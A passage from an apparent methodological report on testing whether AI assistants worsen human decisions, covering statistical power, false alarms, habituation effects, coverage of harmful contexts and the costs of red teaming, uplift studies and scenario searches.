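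The weakness of this rule is that an early mistake is permanent. A context with a 30-point loss has about a 7% chance of looking no worse than a typical harmless one after the first round, and a context with a 10-point loss has about a 30% chance. The evaluator should therefore exempt contexts from early rejection if a mistake there would be very serious. Adaptive allocation also requires quick scoring, which is easy with reference answers but hard when experts must grade each decision.

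### False alarms and misleading numbers

A large search will flag some harmless contexts as harmful. Suppose an evaluator tests all 1,024 contexts with 290 judgements per group, and assistance causes a 10-point loss in ten of them. The tests should detect about eight of the ten. Each harmless context has a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly harmful, so the tests will also flag about 25 of those, and about three-quarters of the flagged contexts will be harmless. A stricter threshold, such as *p* < 0.005, reduces the false alarms to two or three, but it also reduces the number of harmful contexts detected to about five, unless the evaluator recruits more people.

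Small studies overestimate the losses they detect. With 20 judgements per group, a true loss of 10 points can reach statistical significance only if the measured loss is about 27 points or more. An organisation that believed the larger figure might withdraw a useful assistant or pay for an elaborate repair.

Repeated judgements by the same person also provide less information than independent ones, because a careless participant is likely to be careless more than once. If each person judges *m* cases in a context and the correlation between two of their judgements is ρ, the evaluator needs 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many judgements. With 16 cases each, as in the dermatology experiment, and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.5, so the 736 decisions would be worth about 294 independent ones for estimating average accuracy. The evaluator can avoid most of this loss by giving each participant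 at most one case from each context. Each context also needs several cases, since 290 people judging one photograph show only how people respond to that photograph.

Spreading the cases out does not stop people from changing as they go. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with this. They divide the full effect of assistance into an immediate effect, on someone using it for the first time, and a habituation effect, which is the further change after repeated use:

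full effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

For instance, an assistant might raise a new user's accuracy by 4 points, but habituation might later lower it by 10, for a net effect of −6. A one-hour experiment would measure an effect close to +4.

Many researchers save money by randomly switching the AI on and off for the same person. But the AI changes people's habits, which affects their unaided decisions, and their assisted decisions reflect only part-time use. Wang and Baiocchi show that this biases the results if people come to trust the AI more, start ignoring alerts or gradually learn when the AI is right. They propose giving some participants the AI throughout, giving others no AI, and having further groups start or stop using it at staggered times. This design separates the effects, including the effect of losing the AI, but its estimates are less precise for the same number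 of people.

Differences in how the groups record their answers can also look like an effect of assistance. In the data from Shi and colleagues, software at first discarded 25.8% of the unaided answers to CulturalBench, a set of cultural-knowledge questions, because raters had typed them in an unexpected format. It discarded only 0.08% of the answers from the interface that divided questions into smaller ones. This difference accounted for most of the interface's apparent advantage on CulturalBench until the researchers recovered the missing answers.

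### Share of contexts and share of harm

Coverage can mean the share of relevant contexts that a search has examined, or the share of the expected harm that occurs in the examined contexts. The expected harm from a context is its frequency times the loss of accuracy there times the seriousness of each mistake. These invented contexts show how much the two kinds of coverage can differ.

| Invented context | Cases per 10,000 | Loss of accuracy | Extra mistakes | Judgements to confirm |
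|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common condition, slightly misleading summary | 500 | 10 points | 50 | 580 |
| Uncommon condition, incomplete citation | 100 | 20 points | 20 | 158 |
| Rare condition, confident wrong answer | 10 | 30 points | 3 | 72 |

An evaluator who tested only the last two contexts would have covered two-thirds of the contexts but less than a third of the extra mistakes. The context that is easiest to confirm causes the fewest extra mistakes. A search that targeted the most dramatic failures would miss most of the harm.

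The order changes if some mistakes are much worse than others. If the rare condition is a fast-growing cancer and each mistake does 30 times as much harm as one in the other contexts, that condition accounts for 56% of the total harm. Evaluators should therefore estimate how often each context occurs and how serious its mistakes are before they recruit anyone. They can often get the frequencies from past records, which costs far less than an experiment.

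The share of harm is the more useful measure, but nobody can calculate it exactly because the total includes harm in contexts that the search missed.

### Contexts nobody has found

Evaluators can use random sampling to estimate an upper limit on how common undiscovered harmful contexts are. If a share *p* of all cases falls in harmful contexts, the chance of finding none in *n* random cases is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300 random cases without a failure, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

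The rule works well for checking an AI's output, because each case needs only one check. An evaluator could run the court assistant on 300 random filings and count how often it missed a contradictory page. Using the rule to find degradation costs far more, because each context needs its own comparison between people with and without assistance. At 72 judgements per context, 300 contexts take 21,600 judgements, or about $180,000 of clinicians' time. Each comparison misses a 30-point loss 20% of the time, which raises the limit from 1% to 1.25%. Seven or eight harmless contexts would also appear harmful by chance and need another test.

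In a court with 30,000 requests a year, a limit of 1.25% would still allow 375 in harmful contexts. The rule also requires a random sample of the real work, so testing 300 contexts that came from guide words puts no limit on harmful contexts the guide words did not suggest.

Another approach is to have two teams search independently and compare what they find. Suppose one team finds 12 harmful contexts and the other finds 10, with six in common. The second team found half of the first team's contexts. If its 10 contexts are also half of all the harmful ones, there are 20 in total. The teams have found 16 between them, so about four would remain.

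This estimate is reliable only if the teams search independently. Two teams with the same training and the same guide words will tend to find the same contexts and miss the same ones. If there were another 20 contexts that neither team's method could reveal, the lists would not change, and the estimate would still be 20 in total. A large overlap may therefore mean only that the teams search in similar ways, though a small one is good evidence that many contexts remain to be found. Teams with different methods, such as one that starts from the case and one that starts from the user's actions, would give a more believable estimate.

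### The price of three designs

Published budgets range from thousands of dollars to millions, partly because they count different things. The 180 participants in *ScrapeBench* cost $2,160, including fees. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) estimates the cost of a 750-person study at $11,000 to $15,000, excluding the researchers' time. The laboratory trial with 153 novices described earlier cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year, according to a post by one of its organisers on METR's website (2026). *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, found that the main barrier to studies with people was a lack of time, funding and access to participants.

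To compare the approaches, suppose a hospital group wants to test an assistant like the one in the dermatology experiment. Participants receive $100 an hour and judge 12 cases each. Researchers, red teamers and medical advisers cost $200 an hour, based on a post on the forum LessWrong, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, which puts 50 hours of engineers' time at about $10,000. Unaided accuracy is 80%. The hours below are assumptions.

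| Item | Red teaming the model | Average-effect uplift study | Scenario search with confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for failures | 80 hours: $16,000 | None | 200 hours: $40,000 |
| Preparing cases or checking answers | 40 hours: $8,000 | 50 hours: $10,000 | 200 hours: $40,000 |
| Running and analysing the experiment | None | 400 hours: $80,000 | 400 hours: $80,000 |
| Participants | None | 382 people: $38,200 | 336 people: $33,600 |
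| Total | $24,000 | $128,200 | $193,600 |

The uplift study is designed to detect a 5-point fall in average accuracy. That takes 1,090 independent judgements per group, or about 2,290 after allowing for a correlation of 0.1 between judgements by the same person.

In the scenario search, five people spend a week listing contexts and screening them on paper, which leaves 12. A week may be optimistic, because the advisory committee complained about how much effort ATHEANA demanded, and the NRC's guide gives no figure to check the estimate against. A first round, with 20 judgements per group in each context, reduces the 12 contexts to about four. A second round tests those four on new participants, with 66 judgements per group in each context. Only three of each participant's 12 cases come from the suspicious contexts, so that participants don't learn to expect a trap. The two rounds need 1,008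 judgements of suspicious cases, so they need 336 people.

The other nine cases are ordinary, and analysing them would reveal a fall in average accuracy of about 6 points or more, which is close to the smallest fall the uplift study is designed to detect. For an extra $65,000, the hospital group would get a search and almost the same information about average accuracy. However, the planted failures might make participants warier of the AI on ordinary cases, so the two averages would not be strictly comparable.

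| | Red teaming the model | Average-effect uplift study | Scenario search with confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Thousands of prompts, but no user decisions | Common contexts, in proportion to their frequency | 12 suspicious contexts, plus ordinary cases |
| Cost | $24,000 | $128,000 | $194,000 |
| Time (assumed) | 3 weeks | 4 months | 6 months |
| What a clean result means | Testers did not obtain the outputs they were looking for | An average loss of 5 points or more is unlikely | A loss of 30 points or more is unlikely in any one of the tested contexts |

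"Unlikely" is weaker than it sounds, because both experiments would miss a loss of the stated size about one time in five. A clean search is also weak evidence against smaller losses. A context with a 10-point loss has only about a 43% chance of advancing past the first round, and confirming losses that small in four contexts would cost about $141,000 in participants' pay, compared with about $18,000 for 30-point losses. Untested contexts could still be dangerous. An expert interviewed in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about misuse studies, where finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on others.

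Staff time makes up most of the cost of both experiments, so recruiting cheaper participants saves less than it might seem. It could also lead the search to the wrong contexts. In the interviews by Paskov and colleagues, a researcher studying legal work described recruiting law students because lawyers were too expensive. Using students may be acceptable for estimating an average, but in the mammogram re-analysis the harm appeared only among the best readers, and a search that used only students could have missed it.

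Red teaming is the cheapest option here, and a search with simulated users would cost little beyond programming and computing time. But tests without participants can still be expensive. According to METR's post, two leading biology benchmarks cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million, comparable with the $1.9 million trial. Developers can rerun a benchmark on every new model, although the post notes that most benchmarks soon become too easy for new models.

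### Who should pay, and when to skip the search

A search is worth its cost if

chance of finding a harmful context × mistakes prevented × cost of each mistake > cost of the search and the repair

Suppose the search has a 50% chance of finding contexts that cause 20 extra mistakes per 10,000 decisions, and the assistant will stay in use for two years. A clinic that makes 5,000 decisions a year would prevent 10 mistakes on average over those two years. Ignoring the cost of repairs, the search would pay for itself only if each mistake cost more than about $19,000. For a developer whose customers make 500,000 decisions a year, the break-even cost per mistake is about $190.

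The developer is therefore the obvious one to pay for the search, but it may not want to publish evidence against its own product. The people who suffer from the mistakes often have no say. In the court example, the court saves time while defendants lose wages over debts that it should have rejected. Regulators, insurers or a group of customers have more reason to pay for an independent search than any single user does. They could also share cases, and experts told Paskov and colleagues that this would bring large economies of scale. Testing a second assistant in the same experiment could add only about $17,000 in participants' pay, because both assistants could be compared with the same unaided group.

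METR's post argues that people with the skills to run large trials are harder to find than funding. Because AI companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, the post proposes regular trials, perhaps twice a year, outside the release schedule. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested using staged releases, in which some customers already receive a system before others. For example, a hospital group could introduce an assistant at a randomly chosen half of its clinics first and compare them with the rest at little extra cost. It would still have to decide in advance which contexts to examine.

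A full search makes little sense if its result would not change anyone's decision. If a small trial already shows that an assistant makes people's decisions worse on average, the organisation can withdraw it without finding out exactly where it does so. If mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, ordinary complaints may reveal the problem soon enough. And if engineers can remove a suspected cause in an afternoon, as with the outdated recommendations in the court tool, they should do so rather than spend months proving that it misleads people. Small organisations can still afford the part of the search that needs no participants. A few experienced users with a list of guide words can find problems like the court tool's in a day, for a few thousand dollars.
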